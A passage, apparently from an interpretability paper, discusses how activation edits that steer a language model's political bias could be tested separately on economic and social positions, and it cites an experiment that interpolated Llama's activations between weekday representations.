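| $g_-$ | neither moves | taxes move right, abortion moves left |

Most political steering studies make only the first edit, for which the predictions are the same. The other two edits require good estimates of $u_E$ and $u_S$, which might come from matched pairs of statements that differ on one issue. The result could also depend on which behaviour is measured. The model's vocabulary might depend on the sum of the positions, while its answers to policy questions depend on each position separately. The bundle would then be a feature for word choice but not for policy answers.

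Bhalla and colleagues ran an experiment of roughly this kind on their curved representations. They moved Llama's activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the probabilities of its answers changed smoothly. Colours and temperatures gave similar results, so later layers seem to use these concepts as continuous quantities. The group of latents for political bias would need the same test, with economic and social questions counted separately.
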